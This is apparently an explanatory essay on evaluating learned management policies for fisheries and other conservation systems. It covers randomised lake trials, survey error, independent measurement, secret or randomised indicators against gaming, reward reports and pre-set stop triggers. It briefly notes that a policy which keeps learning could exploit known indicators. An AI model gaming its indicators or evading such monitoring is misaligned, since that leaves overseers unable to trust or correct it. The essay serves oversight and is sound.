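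Random assignment is the cleanest way to isolate a rule's effect, but governments can't place national parks at random, as Mongabay's *Measuring what works in conservation* (2026) points out. Fishing quotas are easier to randomise when they cover many similar lakes. Alberta, for example, could randomly choose 15 of its roughly 30 managed walleye lakes to use a learned rule and keep the existing rule on the rest. If the average stock rose from 100 to 120 on the first group and from 100 to 115 on the second, the estimated effect of the learned rule would be 20 minus 15, or 5. Anglers might move from lakes with tight limits to the others, which would distort the comparison. The evaluators would then have to count fishing trips on both groups, or assign whole districts instead of single lakes.

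A trial on a single large river has no such comparison. The best substitute may be similar rivers elsewhere, or a model's forecast of what would happen under the old rule, published before the new policy starts. Both are weaker comparisons, and the forecast depends on the same kind of ecological model that the trial is meant to check.

### Slow signals and the cost of surveys

Ecological feedback is often too slow to reveal a mistake before it does much damage. In the trial above, a learned policy reduces the stock from 5 to 4.5 in the first year when the growth rate is half what was expected. Managers using a survey with a 10 per cent error couldn't tell that decline from bad luck. After ten years the stock is about 2.4.

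For a stock falling by 3 per cent a year, nine annual surveys with that error are needed before the estimated trend is likely to reach twice its standard error. By then the stock will have lost more than a fifth of its fish. Halving the survey error would cut the number of surveys to six but require roughly four times as much netting. These figures leave out natural swings in the population, which would lengthen the wait.

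Faster indicators can help if they change before the stock does. A drop in the number of young fish may appear years before the adult stock shrinks, and satellites can detect forest clearance within weeks. But a quick indicator is still a proxy, and paying people for it brings back the problems of paying for means instead of ends.

Surveys also use money that could go to conservation. An agency that can't monitor everything could focus on damage that would be hard to reverse and on the goals its simulator leaves out, which earlier tests can't have covered. If it can't afford to detect a serious failure before the failure becomes permanent, it has a good reason to keep the simpler rule.

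### Who measures and what they reveal

The people a measure rewards should not control the data behind it. Manheim suggests asking who can change the data, whether participants or administrators could manipulate the system, and whether each side could see the other doing it. For a learned quota rule, the interested parties include the software company, the fishing fleet and perhaps the agency that bought the system. A separate body could run the surveys, with a budget that none of these parties can cut after a bad result.

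Manheim also discusses keeping some measures secret, choosing them at random, using several at once, and deciding on them after the work is done. Random choice suits field surveys. Suppose a wetland has 100 possible survey points and a contractor keeps ten in excellent condition while the rest dry out. If the surveyors always visit those ten, the wetland scores 100 per cent. If they pick ten points at random each time, it scores 10 per cent on average.

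These methods work a little differently on software. A policy that has finished training can't respond to a hidden indicator, but its developers can, and so can a policy that keeps learning from field data. The agency therefore has to withhold the measurements from the company and keep them out of the training data.

Manheim acknowledges that secrecy makes people less likely to trust a system, because they can't see how it judges them. A fisher who loses income is entitled to ask why. One compromise is to publish the full list of possible indicators and the method of drawing them, then reveal the selection after the survey. Manheim bases his design arguments mostly on human institutions, and his paper doesn't test these methods on ecological software.

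### Reward reports and stop rules

Someone who inherits the system in ten years will need to know why the reward was designed as it was. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose that designers record this in a public document and keep it updated. The document lists the kinds of feedback they considered, the performance measures they compared, and their reasons for thinking the states, actions and rewards were appropriate. It also sets out when they must revise the document. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes a form with six sections, including one on expected failures and one on the system's accountability to outside organisations.

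A reward report for a fishery could include the panel's ranking, the loopholes the team tried, the results in every test model, and the goals nobody measured. Gilbert and colleagues want outside auditors to use such reports and courts to be able to examine them. Writing a report doesn't improve the reward, and a team can document a bad choice thoroughly. The report helps most when it contains predictions that later surveys could show to be wrong.

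Revising a document is also much weaker than switching off a policy. The agency should decide before the first quota what will trigger a stop, because afterwards there will be people with jobs and reputations that depend on continuing. Reasonable triggers for a fishery include:

- two surveys in a row below the stock limit
- a stock or temperature outside the range covered in training
- a missed survey
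- a large fall in a held-out measure compared with the lakes under the old rule

Monitoring thresholds need to allow for survey error. Suppose the true stock is 10 per cent above its limit and surveys have a 10 per cent error. A single survey will fall below the limit about 18 per cent of the time, so a one-survey trigger would almost certainly cause a false alarm within 20 years. Requiring two low surveys in a row reduces the chance to about 3 per cent for any given pair. But if the stock is really 10 per cent below the limit, the first two surveys will fail to trigger the alarm about a quarter of the time. An agency worried about irreversible collapse may therefore prefer the one-survey trigger, despite its false alarms.

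Missing data also triggers action under the whaling procedure. If nobody produces a new abundance estimate for eight years, the catch limit starts to shrink towards zero. This gives whalers who want a quota a reason to support surveys, whereas under many other rules an old, optimistic estimate could allow catches to continue.

The agency also needs a rule to fall back on if it stops using the optimiser. A fishery can close for a season, but a dam has to release some water every day, and suddenly returning to an old rule might cause a flood or dry out a spawning ground. The agency should test the handover in the simulator, name the person who can order it, and keep staff who know how to run the old rule by hand.
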